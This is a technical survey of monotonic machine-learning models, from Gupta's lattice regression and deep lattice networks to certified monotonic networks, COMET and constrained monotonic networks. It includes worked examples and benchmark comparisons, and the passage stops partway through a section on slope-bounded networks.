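# Maya Gupta's lattice models and the later research on monotonic neural networks

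## Lattice models and deep lattice networks, 2009 to 2017

A function is monotonic in an input if its output never decreases when that input increases and all other inputs stay the same. Many prediction problems have inputs that should behave this way. For example, a larger house should not lower a price estimate, and heavier traffic should not shorten a predicted drive. A machine-learning model trained on noisy examples can break these rules. Between 2009 and 2017 Maya Gupta, first at the University of Washington and later at Google, worked with colleagues on models that cannot break them. They built these models from lattices, which are look-up tables of values on a regular grid. Between the grid points, the model interpolates. The work began with colour correction for printers and ended with deep lattice networks (DLNs), which stack lattices in layers. Later researchers used DLNs as a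 baseline, an existing method that new methods try to outperform.

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) introduces monotonicity with the example of a model that predicts whether to lend to someone. Its output should not fall when the applicant's income rises and nothing else about the application changes. Formally, a function f is monotonic in input d if f(x) ≥ f(z) for every pair of inputs x and z that agree everywhere except in d, where x[d] ≥ z[d]. The rule covers every pair of applicants who differ only in income, including pairs that appear in no data set. It does not determine how applicants compare when they differ in several ways, so a richer applicant with heavy debts may still score below a poorer one with none.

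Most models also have inputs, such as geographic region, with which the output is not known to rise or fall. Gupta's group wanted to learn partially monotonic functions, which are monotonic in some chosen inputs and unrestricted in the others. If the output should fall as an input rises, as a used car's value falls with its mileage, flipping the input's sign makes the relationship an increasing one.

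### Why the group wanted a guarantee

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) describes work with about 50 users on about a dozen practical problems. Some of those users worried that a model could do well on a test set and still behave absurdly on an input the test set did not contain. Monotonicity constraints made them more confident that it would not. The constraints also helped with debugging. When the team plotted the output against one feature and held the rest fixed, the curve could only rise, which made faults in the features or the training data easier to spot. These are impressions from practice, and Gupta and colleagues concede that interpretability is hard to quantify. They had also expected users to read the values in the look-up tables directly, but users rarely did.

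They tested the third reason, less overfitting, on a task that matched duplicate business listings. With only 8,000 training examples, test accuracy was 81.9% with the constraints and 81.4% without them, a statistically significant difference. They also tested a video-ranking model for YouTube. On recorded clicks, the unconstrained version was about half a percent better at picking the preferred video of a pair. In live experiments, where the model had to rank all videos, the constrained version did better on measures of user engagement, though they do not say by how much. They attribute the reversal to the click data, which covered mostly videos that the old system had already ranked highly. In their explanation, the unconstrained model gained accuracy on those videos by fitting them in ways that made its predictions worse where examples were sparse.

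So the group wanted monotonicity by construction, meaning that the model's form guarantees it whatever allowed parameter values training produces.

### Earlier monotonic networks

The oldest way to guarantee that a neural network is monotonic is to forbid negative weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through an increasing function. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower the output of any later unit. Archer and Wang built networks on this idea in 1993 and tested them on problems with two features and at most 50 examples.

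Restricting weights to positive values makes a network less flexible. With ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, it can represent only convex functions. Networks with other units are limited too. Daniels and Velikova (2010), in *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks*, set out to correct misunderstandings about positive-weight networks. According to Gupta and colleagues, Daniels and Velikova showed that these networks need as many hidden layers as inputs to approximate every monotonic function, and gave a realistic two-input function that a network with one hidden layer cannot fit.

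Joseph Sill's *Monotonic Networks* had proposed a way around this in 1998, called the min-max network. It sorts linear functions with non-negative weights into groups. Each group outputs the maximum of its members, and the network outputs the minimum over the groups. The maximum or minimum of increasing functions is also increasing, so the whole network is monotonic. The maxima can form convex parts of a surface, and the minima can form concave parts. Sill proved that with enough groups and functions per group, the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes.

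Sill tested his monotonic network on 196 corporate bonds, predicting each bond's rating from ten financial ratios. Test error was 3.43, against 3.77 for the best ordinary neural network and 4.09 for a linear model. Daniels and Velikova later extended the design to partially monotonic problems. This work solved the representation problem in theory, but You and colleagues point out that nobody had demonstrated any of these networks on more than ten features or trained one on more than a few thousand examples.

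### How a lattice works

Lattices came from colour conversion. Printers and displays convert colours millions of times a second, and the standard way to do this fast is to store a table of conversions and interpolate between its entries. The table was usually filled by fitting a regression model to measured colours and reading off its values at the grid points. In *Lattice Regression* (2009), Garcia and Gupta argued that this ignores the errors introduced by interpolation. They chose all the grid values jointly so that the interpolated outputs came as close as possible to the training data, with a penalty on large jumps between neighbours. In their printer experiments, this cut mean error by as much as 25% compared with Gaussian process regression, a standard flexible method. The method did not yet include monotonicity constraints.

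The smallest useful lattice has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. It has four parameters, one for each corner of the unit square, and each parameter is the model's output at that corner. At any other point, the output is a weighted average of the four parameters. Each corner's weight is the product of two factors, one per input. The factor is the input itself where the corner's coordinate is 1, and one minus the input where it is 0. For the input (0.5, 0.25), the sum is as follows.

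| Corner | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.0375 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.0500 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.1125 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.1125 |
| Output | | | 0.3125 |

This is multilinear interpolation. The function is linear along each input separately, but the effect of one input depends on the other. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 when the second input is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1.

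Those two differences also determine whether the model is monotonic in the first input. At any point, the slope in that direction is (1 − x₂)(0.3 − 0.1) + x₂(0.9 − 0.4), a weighted average of the changes along the two parallel edges. If neither change is negative, the slope is never negative. The condition is also necessary, because the corners are themselves possible inputs. Lowering the last value from 0.9 to 0.35 would make the model fall from 0.4 to 0.35 along one edge, so it would no longer be monotonic in the first input.

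Gupta and colleagues proved that a lattice with any number of inputs is monotonically increasing in a given input exactly when no corner value exceeds that of its neighbour one step up in that input. Checking monotonicity over the whole input range is hard for most nonlinear models, but for a lattice it requires only a finite number of comparisons between pairs of parameters. These comparisons are linear inequalities, so if the measure of error is convex, training a single lattice under them remains a convex problem, with no inferior local solutions.

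They also used a faster scheme, simplex interpolation, which sorts the inputs by size and takes a weighted average of the values at only S + 1 corners of an S-input lattice. At (0.5, 0.25) it puts weight 0.5 on (0, 0), 0.25 on (1, 0) and 0.25 on (1, 1), which gives 0.35. The same inequalities guarantee monotonicity. With 20 inputs, one evaluation took 750 nanoseconds, compared with about 12 milliseconds for multilinear interpolation.

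### Calibrators, and the limit on size

A lattice with two grid points per input is coarse. Distance to a business, for example, matters a great deal over the first hundred metres but hardly at all over the tenth kilometre. More grid points would capture this, but each one added multiplies the size of the table. The 2016 team instead passed each input through a calibrator, a one-dimensional piecewise linear function that rescales the input before it enters the next layer. Training the calibrators and the lattice together makes the optimization problem non-convex. In a task that scored how well advertisements matched searches, a calibrated model with 57 parameters reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for an uncalibrated model with 1,024 parameters.

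The harder limit is the number of inputs. Even with only two grid points per input, a lattice over S inputs has 2^S corners, so each extra input doubles the size of the table. The largest number of features in the 2016 case studies was 16, which means 65,536 parameters. Fifteen of those features were monotonic, and each added 32,768 inequality constraints, nearly half a million in total. Training took about five hours on just 20,000 examples, with most of that time spent handling the constraints. Gupta and her coauthors estimated the practical limit at not much more than 20 features. Finer grids increase the number of parameters further. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025), a recent application of DLNs, gives the count as k^D for k points along each of D inputs.

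An obvious solution is to average many small lattices, each of which uses only a few of the features. A sum of monotonic functions with non-negative weights is monotonic, so the average is still guaranteed to be monotonic. Two features can interact nonlinearly only if they share a lattice, so it matters which features are grouped together. *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, published by Canini, Cotter and colleagues in 2016, introduced a method called Crystals for choosing the groups. Crystals first trains a two-input lattice on every pair of features and measures how much the slopes of parallel edges differ. This measure, called torsion, is the squared difference between the slopes. In the worked example above, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.5, so the torsion is 0.09. A purely linear pair has zero torsion. Crystals then assigns features to lattices at random and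 keeps swapping features between lattices as long as a swap brings more high-torsion pairs together. A pair that already shares one lattice counts for less in the next, which keeps the lattices diverse.

This took monotonic models to 54 features. On that problem, Crystals was 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points more accurate than a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees and does not guarantee monotonicity. The forest also needed about ten times the memory and evaluation time. On Adult, a public data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, Crystals scored 85.53% and the forest 85.21%. A single lattice scored 85.36% with constraints and 84.96% without.

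Random forests may have been too weak a baseline for *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (2016). In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer noted that XGBoost, a popular package for boosted decision trees, easily passed 86% accuracy on the Adult dataset. Another doubted that anyone could interpret an ensemble of hundreds of lattices, and the paper does not explain how to do so.

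### Deep lattice networks

Crystals has to decide on its feature groups before the main training starts, and the number of pairs to test grows with the square of the number of features. You and colleagues found that above 50 features this step could take a large fraction of total training time. Their DLN learns the grouping during training. It alternates three kinds of layer:

- A linear layer forms weighted sums of its inputs. It keeps two separate weight matrices, one for monotonic inputs, whose entries must all be non-negative, and one for the rest, whose entries can take any sign.
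- A calibrator layer rescales each value separately to the range from 0 to 1. On monotonic inputs the calibrator's output values must not decrease from one keypoint to the next.
- A lattice layer holds a group of small lattices, each of which obeys the neighbour inequalities for its monotonic inputs.

The version in the final experiments has six layers, in this order: calibrators, linear, calibrators, lattices, calibrators, linear. Because a linear layer comes before the lattices, each lattice input can be a blend of many features, learned in training.

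The network is monotonic from end to end because a composition of monotonic functions is monotonic. If income rises, its calibrator's output does not fall, so neither does any sum in the next layer that includes it, nor any lattice that receives such a sum, and so on to the output. This requires every step along the way to be monotonic, so the design has a rule that if a component has even one monotonic input, the next layer must treat its output as monotonic too. Income therefore never reaches the output through an unconstrained weight. Unrestricted features can still interact with income, but only inside a lattice.

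During training, each gradient step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error on a batch of examples, and the new values may violate some of the inequalities. After every step, the algorithm projects the parameters back, which means moving them to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. For a linear layer, this just sets negative weights to zero. For a calibrator, it averages neighbours that are out of order, so that output values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45. Lattices have no such shortcut, so the team ran an iterative solver whose computation grows with S × 2^S, which is one reason to keep each lattice small.

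Depth adds nothing if the layers are all multilinear lattices. Seungil You and colleagues proved that when lattices over separate sets of features feed into another lattice, the result equals one large lattice over all the features. A multilinear lattice is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above one, and multiplying such polynomials cannot create a square if they share no variables. The calibrators and linear layers between the lattices allow a DLN to represent functions that a single large lattice cannot.

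For simplex interpolation, they show that a linear layer and two layers of lattices can approximate any partially monotonic function on the unit cube, if the linear layer is wide enough. A simplex lattice returns its smallest input when every corner is set to 0 except the all-ones corner, which is set to 1. It returns its largest input when every corner is set to 1 except the all-zeros corner, which is set to 0. Lattices can therefore compute the minimum and maximum in a min-max network, and Daniels and Velikova had already shown that min-max networks can approximate any partially monotonic function on the unit cube. All the experiments in the paper used multilinear interpolation, however, so the theorem does not directly cover the networks that the team tested.

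### The 2017 results

The team compared DLNs with Crystals and with their own implementation of the min-max network on Adult and on three private Google problems. The Google problems were classifying what a user wants (User Intent), predicting a human rating of a candidate result (Rater Score), and predicting whether a result adds information to another one (Usefulness). The scores below are test accuracies, except for Rater Score, which uses mean squared error on test data (lower is better).

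| Task (features, of which monotonic) | DLN | Crystals | Min-max network | DLN parameters | Crystals parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (90, 4) | 86.08% | 85.87% | 84.63% | 40,549 | 3,360 |
| User Intent (49, 19) | 72.48% | 72.01% | 72.02% | 27,903 | 15,840 |
| Rater Score (10, 10) | 1.2096 | 1.2109 | 1.3447 | 81,601 | 1,980 |
| Usefulness (9, 9) | 65.26% | 65.13% | 63.65% | 81,051 | 9,920 |

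The DLN performs best every time, but its lead over Crystals is small and it uses far more parameters. On Adult, the gain of 0.21 percentage points is about 34 more correct answers out of 16,281, from a model twelve times as large. That gain is smaller than the expected sampling error in either accuracy figure. On Rater Score, the error drops by about a tenth of a percent, with 41 times the parameters. The lead on Usefulness is about ten test examples. The paper gives one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of these differences would disappear with another random start.

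The User Intent result is more convincing. Its test set has 176,792 examples, so a gain of 0.47 points is unlikely to be sampling noise. It is also a harder test than the others because the training data came from the United States and the test data from 20 other countries. The version of the paper that You and colleagues posted in September 2017 also lists a smaller DLN for this task, with 16,893 parameters, about the size of the Crystals model. It scored 72.59% on the test set, slightly above the main DLN, though it had done worse on the validation data that the team used to choose between models. The main DLN's extra size may therefore not have been necessary for this task.

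The improvement over the older networks is much clearer on three of the four tasks. On Rater Score, both lattice models had about a tenth less error than the min-max network. Crystals had already achieved most of that improvement in 2016.

In the NIPS reviews of *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (2017), one reviewer made much the same complaint about the paper's closeness to Crystals, and added that most of the data was not public. Another asked for a comparison with an ordinary, unconstrained neural network. The published tables include only monotonic models, so they show which of these did best but not how much the monotonicity guarantee raised or lowered accuracy.

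Adult was the only one of the four data sets that outsiders could use, but its scores need care when compared across papers. Crystals scored 85.53% in the 2016 paper, which used 12 features and 9,769 test examples, and 85.87% in the 2017 paper, which expanded the categories into 90 features and used 16,281 test examples.

### The release of TensorFlow Lattice

On October 11, 2017, Google released TensorFlow Lattice, an open-source add-on to its machine-learning library, TensorFlow. Gupta, Pfeifer and You (2017), in *TensorFlow Lattice*, explain its purpose with a model that recommends coffee shops. A flexible model trained on users in Tokyo, where cafes are close together, may fit the noise in the data and then, for users in Texas, sometimes rank the farther of two otherwise equal cafes higher. With the library, a developer can specify that greater distance must never raise a cafe's score,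 and training enforces that constraint.

The package came with ready-made models of increasing complexity: calibrators followed by a linear function for very small data sets, a single calibrated lattice for about two to ten features, and ensembles of lattices for ten or more. It also included penalties that make a lattice flatter or suppress unnecessary interactions between features. TensorFlow's current documentation lists further constraints, including diminishing returns and a single peak. The 2017 release did not include a ready-made DLN. Users had to assemble one from the library's calibrators, lattice layers and projection steps, and choose the number of layers, lattices and inputs per lattice.

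## Checking ordinary neural networks for monotonicity, 2020

A lattice model's form guarantees monotonicity, but two research groups argued at NeurIPS in 2020 that this form is too restrictive. Liu, Han and colleagues, in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, objected that DLNs need many parameters to perform well and that specially designed monotonic architectures are hard to implement. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, called lattices "structurally rigid". Both groups proposed training an ordinary ReLU network, with weights of either sign, and using a solver to deal with any violations of monotonicity.

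A solver can do this because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any pattern of on and off units, the network has a fixed slope in each input. It is monotonic in income if the income slope is at least zero under every pattern that an applicant could produce. Checking this is difficult because the number of patterns can double with each added unit.

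### Certified monotonic networks

Liu and colleagues start with a penalty on negative slopes. At each training step they draw 1,024 random points from the whole input range, compute the network's slopes there, and add λR(f) to the usual training error, where

R(f) = average over x of Σ max(0, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)²

and the sum runs over the monotonic features ℓ. A positive slope adds nothing, while a slope of −0.3 adds 0.09. The idea was not new. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that Sill and Yaser Abu-Mostafa had penalized violations at sampled points in the 1990s, in *Monotonicity Hints*.

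A penalty at sampled points doesn't guarantee monotonicity between them, and a plot can mislead too. Liu and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a data set of criminal records from Florida, where the task is to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. The predicted risk should rise with four counts of earlier offences. They trained a network with the penalty and plotted the risk for one person while varying each count separately. All four curves looked monotonic. Yet changing several counts together revealed a record with lower counts but a higher risk score, with everything else unchanged.

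The team therefore added certification, a proof by a solver, after training, that a particular network is monotonic over its whole input range. They wrote the question as a mixed integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), the slope in feature ℓ is Σ zᵢaᵢwᵢ,ℓ, where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Two inequalities tie each zᵢ to the input:

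- wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ
- wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ)

Here uᵢ and lᵢ are the largest and smallest values that wᵢ·x + bᵢ can take. The solver finds the smallest slope over all allowed inputs. If that slope is not negative, the network is monotonic.

The solver can certify some monotonic functions that a simpler check cannot. The simpler check multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and accepts the network if no product is negative. For f(x) = 2 ReLU(x + 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, the products are 2 and −1, so this check cannot certify the function. The solver instead minimizes the slope, 2z₁ − z₂, where each z is 1 when its unit is on and 0 when it is off. Setting z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 would give −1, but no input produces these values, because x + 0.1 is always positive and so the first unit is always on. The slope is 2 up to x = 0.5 and 1 after that. Its minimum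 is therefore 1, and the solver certifies the function.

Training also produced such networks. In four networks trained with the method, 28% to 43% of the paths had negative products. A network restricted to non-negative weights has no such paths, so the solver allowed a larger class of monotonic functions.

### The training loop and its limits

The algorithm starts with λ = 1. If certification fails, it multiplies λ by ten and trains again. Liu and colleagues found that the plain penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so they modified it with a small positive constant b. The printed formula probably contains a sign error, because its term max(b, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)² is constant for every slope above −b and so would not push a slightly negative slope upwards.

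Reviewers asked whether the loop is guaranteed to end. One noted that if the penalty is already zero at the sampled points, multiplying it by a larger λ changes nothing. That reviewer raised the paper's score after learning that the algorithm draws new points at every step, which makes it less likely to keep missing places where the network isn't monotonic. In tests on two networks, the smallest slope generally rose with λ, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the loop will end.

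Certification took less than 4 seconds for a network with 100 neurons in its first layer, on a machine with 48 cores. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 integer variables. However, the solver can stop once it has shown that the smallest slope is not below zero, even if it has not found the exact value.

Deeper networks are harder to check because the slope is a sum over all paths through the layers, and the direct formulation needs an extra yes-or-no variable for each combination of units along a path. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, though the paper gives the number only as "more than 800". Liu and colleagues expected the solvers of the time to fail to finish within a time limit such as an hour.

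They avoided this by splitting a deep network into blocks of two layers and certifying each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network, but a network can also be monotonic when its blocks are not. For example, if one block turns x into −x and the next reverses the sign again, the network returns x, which is monotonic, but both blocks fail the test. To avoid rejecting good networks for this reason, they applied the training penalty to each block, which steers the network towards solutions that the solver can certify. One reviewer asked whether a network without this restriction would be more accurate. That cannot be determined from the published experiments, because the unrestricted check required too much computation to run.

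Liu and colleagues' method involves more design choices than their description suggests. They write that their training needs no special architecture or constraints on the weights, but in the appendix they set some weights to zero so that monotonic features reach only half the neurons in every second layer. The monotonicity constraints apply only to that half. This resembles the DLN's separate treatment of monotonic and unrestricted inputs. They also limit every second layer to 20 neurons, because the penalty becomes hard to estimate by sampling in many dimensions.

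### The DLN against certified networks

Liu and colleagues compared their networks with six other monotonic methods on four public data sets. The scores below are for the DLN and the certified network, averaged over three runs. They are root-mean-square error (lower is better) for Blog Feedback, which predicts the number of comments on a blog post, and accuracy for the other data sets.

| Data set (features, of which monotonic) | DLN | Certified network | DLN parameters | Certified parameters |
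| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS (13, 4) | 67.9% ± 0.3 | 68.8% ± 0.2 | 31,403 | 23,112 |
| Blog Feedback (276, 8) | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 0.158 ± 0.001 | 27,903 | 8,492 |
| Loan Defaulter (28, 5) | 65.1% ± 0.2 | 65.2% ± 0.1 | 29,949 | 8,502 |
| Chest X-ray (4 plus an image, 2) | 65.4% ± 0.1 | 66.3% ± 1.0 | 39,949 | 12,792 |

The certified network has a better average result than the DLN on all four data sets, but mostly by a small margin. On COMPAS, it classified about 11 more of the 1,235 people in the test set correctly, a difference within the sampling error of either accuracy figure. XGBoost with monotonicity constraints also beat the DLN there, with 68.5% accuracy. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the certified network was not statistically better than the DLN on Loan Defaulter or the chest X-rays, and doubted error bars based on three runs. The reduction in parameters is much clearer,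 since the certified network needed about a third as many as the DLN on three of the four data sets.

The chest X-ray comparison was uneven. The task was to predict disease from an X-ray and four other pieces of patient information. All the models used ResNet-18, an existing image network, to turn each X-ray into numerical features. The DLN used these features unchanged, while the certified network could also adjust ResNet-18 during training, known as end-to-end training. With the same fixed features, the certified network scored 62.3%, three points below the DLN and the lowest result in Liu and colleagues' table. It scored highest only with end-to-end training.

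Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method and state, without explaining why, that DLNs cannot train end to end. Seungil You and colleagues had built each DLN layer as a TensorFlow operation and trained the layers together by gradient descent, so in principle the same error signal could continue back into an image network. A fairer test would have trained the DLN and the image network together. Without that comparison, the X-ray result mostly measures the value of adapting the image features.

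The parameter counts that Liu and colleagues report for Blog Feedback are also odd. They give 27,903 for the DLN and 15,840 for Crystals, exactly the numbers that Seungil You and colleagues reported in 2017 for User Intent, a different data set with 49 features instead of 276.

Like the 2017 DLN experiments, none of the four comparisons includes an ordinary network without monotonicity constraints.

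### Counterexamples and envelopes

Sivaraman and colleagues' tool, COMET, corrects a trained network's output at prediction time, so the network itself does not have to be monotonic. COMET uses counterexamples, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in a monotonic feature, where the input with the higher value gets the lower output.

To find counterexamples, COMET uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Two conditions describe each ReLU unit, one for when it is on and one for when it is off. The solver looks for two inputs that form a counterexample. For a ReLU network, given enough time, it always either finds such a pair or proves that none exists.

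Counterexamples were common in ordinary trained networks. On Auto MPG, which predicts a car's fuel economy, about half of the cars in the data had one when weight, displacement and horsepower were the monotonic features. On Heart Disease, with blood pressure and cholesterol as the monotonic features, almost 99% of the test patients had one. A counterexample can pair a real patient with a hypothetical one, so the 99% figure does not mean that the network misranked almost every pair of patients in the data.

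COMET repairs the predictions with a monotonic envelope. Suppose a network predicts the following house prices, in tens of thousands of dollars, for houses that differ only in their number of rooms.

| Rooms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's prediction | 12 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| Upper envelope | 12 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Lower envelope | 12 | 13 | 13 | 18 |

The predicted price falls from 15 for three rooms to 13 for four. The upper envelope replaces each prediction with the highest one for the same number of rooms or fewer, so the four-room house gets 15. The lower envelope uses the lowest prediction for the same number of rooms or more, so the three-room house gets 13. Neither envelope can fall as the number of rooms increases. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

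With several monotonic features, the solver must search them together. The preprint's appendix gives an example with two features. A search that changes one feature at a time from (3, 5) might find a high output at (3, 3), but the same search from (7, 5) would never examine (3, 3), because that point differs in both features. The corrected output could then be lower at (7, 5) than at (3, 5), which is the error the envelope should remove. Searching all smaller values of both features at once prevents this, and Sivaraman and colleagues prove that the resulting envelope is monotonic for any underlying function.

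Liu and colleagues had written down the same search around a single input, as a way to detect violations. One of their reviewers thought it unnecessary, since they could certify the whole network. COMET relies mainly on this search. It is much faster than a search over all pairs, because one of the two inputs is already known. On Auto MPG, finding the worst counterexample pair for one monotonic feature took 48.29 minutes, while building the envelope for one prediction added a few seconds. But COMET has to repeat the search for each new prediction.

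### Retraining on counterexamples

The envelope leaves the network unchanged, so COMET also trains the network to be more monotonic. For each training example, the solver finds the worst counterexamples above and below it, and the algorithm adds them to the training data. The counterexamples have no true labels, so in classification they take the label of the original example. In regression, the algorithm labels the original and its counterexamples with the average of the network's current predictions for them. It repeats the search for each batch in every round of training so that old counterexamples do not accumulate.

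Retraining reduced the number of counterexamples in the test data by 62% on average, but the results varied widely. In one of the two Adult experiments, it removed all 84, while on Heart Disease with two monotonic features the average count only fell from about 60 to 40. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore still need the envelope to guarantee monotonicity. When they chose the model with the fewest counterexamples instead of the one with the lowest training error, its envelope had a higher error than that of the original network.

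The published comparison includes an ordinary unconstrained network. The table gives mean squared error for Auto MPG and Boston Housing (a data set of house prices) and accuracy for the other two data sets. The COMET column shows results for retraining combined with the envelope.

| Data set (monotonic features) | Unconstrained network | Min-max network | DLN | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
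| Auto MPG (weight, displacement, horsepower) | 9.33 ± 3.22 | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 8.81 ± 1.81 |
| Boston Housing (crime rate) | 14.37 ± 2.4 | 25.89 ± 2.47 | 12.06 ± 1.44 | 11.07 ± 2.99 |
| Heart Disease (blood pressure, cholesterol) | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Adult (weekly hours) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Enforcing monotonicity did not reduce COMET's accuracy on these tasks, and its average error on the two regression tasks was lower than the unconstrained network's. However, results varied widely across the three random splits, and Adult had only one split. The DLN and COMET performed almost equally on Heart Disease and Adult.

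The DLN does badly on Auto MPG, where its error is about 50% higher than COMET's. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that lattices restrict the functions a model can learn, but overfitting or poor tuning seems a more likely cause here. Making more features monotonic restricts the model further, yet the DLN's error fell from 16.77 with weight as the only monotonic feature to 13.34 with two more. The team tuned the six-layer DLN's training settings and the number of keypoints in its calibrators. Their list of tuned settings does not include the number of lattices or the inputs per lattice, both of which You and colleagues had tuned in 2017.

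In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer worried that an outlier, such as someone with no income but a high credit rating, might cause the upper envelope to give everyone a high rating. Sivaraman and colleagues replied that the envelope depends on the learned function, not on individual data points. To test this, they copied 1% of the data, altered the copies to violate monotonicity, and added them to the data. On Auto MPG with weight as the monotonic feature, COMET's error was then 10.50, against 13.54 for the unconstrained network, and the reviewer accepted the answer.

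The amount of computation the solver needed was a more lasting objection. The largest network in the timing tests had three layers of 128 neurons, and prediction time grew with network size. One reviewer noted that the solver was not guaranteed to return an answer within a reasonable time, which partly defeats the purpose of guaranteeing monotonicity. Another thought the method suited offline use, where nobody is waiting for a result. The main criticisms in NeurIPS's summary of the reviews were the small data sets and the solver's computation at prediction time, but all the reviewers recommended acceptance. Sivaraman and colleagues answered that the extra computation is justified where a violation would be unsafe, unethical or illegal.

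### Later assessments of the cost

Later researchers mostly cited both methods for the amount of computation they require. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) says the overhead of certification could be prohibitive and that COMET's computation time rises steeply with model size and the number of monotonic features. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) also criticizes both kinds of solver for the computation they need. It lists the certified networks among methods that do not guarantee monotonicity, which is true of the penalty alone but not of a network that has passed certification.

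Liu and colleagues outlined an extension to smooth units, which bounds each unit's slope above and below with step functions and passes these bounds to the same kind of solver. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) later presented a method for certifying trained networks that does not require piecewise linear units such as ReLUs.

Faster solvers can help, but checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). A single counterexample quickly shows that a network is not monotonic, but every known method that can confirm monotonicity for any monotonic network may take exponential time. The problem is as hard as certifying that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's output, so the same solvers apply to both. The paper endorses avoiding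 the full check by training on counterexamples or by using architectures that are monotonic by construction. COMET's remaining violations show that retraining alone does not guarantee monotonicity, so a guarantee without a solver still requires a monotonic architecture.

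## Simpler monotonic networks and the reuse of the lattice scores, 2022 to 2026

The certified networks of 2020 needed a solver after training, and COMET needed one for every prediction. To avoid that computation, researchers went back to networks that are monotonic by construction. Most started from the oldest design, a network without negative weights, rather than from lattices, and tried to overcome its limits. Their networks are far smaller than DLNs and mostly have better published scores, but the DLN scores in their comparisons all come from two 2020 papers by rival groups.

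### Why non-negative weights with ReLU are too restrictive

A function of one input is convex if its slope never decreases as the input rises, so its graph can only bend upwards. ReLU is convex because its slope goes from 0 to 1. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function, because ReLU never decreases. A ReLU network with non-negative weights repeats these two steps, so its output is convex however many layers it has.

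Such a network cannot represent an effect that levels off. Suppose the output should be 0, 0.8 and 1 when the input is 0, 0.5 and 1. A convex function's value at the midpoint can be no higher than the average of its two end values, so a network that is right at both ends reaches at most 0.5 there. The best compromise misses all three points by 0.15, and adding units does not reduce this error. The limit also applies to unrestricted inputs that pass through the same layers, even if their first-layer weights can be negative.

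The traditional solution was an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which bends upwards and then downwards as it rises from 0 to 1. Sigmoid networks with enough layers can approximate any continuous monotonic function, but they are hard to train. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* traces this difficulty to the sigmoid's outputs, which are all positive, so nothing cancels out when the next layer sums them with non-negative weights. The sums become large and push the next sigmoids onto the flat part of their curve, where changing a weight has almost no effect. In a test with ten layers of 128 units, the average gradient was 0.00099, compared with 1.259 for the paper's proposed design. A sigmoid network's output is also bounded, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond the range of the training data.

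### Adding reflected activations

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, keep the restricted weights and change the activations. The point reflection of an activation σ(x) is −σ(−x). For ReLU this gives min(0, x), which rises until x reaches zero and is flat from there on. It never falls, but it bends downwards where ReLU bends upwards. One unit of each kind is enough for the example above:

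f(x) = 0.6 + 0.4 ReLU(x) + 1.2 min(0, x − 0.5)

This function equals 0, 0.8 and 1 at the three points, and both weights are positive.

In each layer, one group of units uses the original activation, a second uses its reflection, and a third uses a bounded activation made from both. With ReLU, the bounded activation equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. To keep the network monotonic, the first layer replaces each weight on an increasing input with its absolute value and each weight on a decreasing input with minus its absolute value. It leaves weights on unrestricted inputs unchanged. Later layers replace every weight with its absolute value.

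Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that their networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function. The proof uses only the bounded units and allows as many layers as there are inputs. Their best networks had far fewer layers, and networks made mostly of unbounded units were easier to train, so the theorem does little to explain why the method worked well in practice.

### Bounding the slope

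*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* leaves the weights free to be negative. The method trains a network g whose slope in every input stays between −λ and λ, and then adds λ times each monotonic input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ

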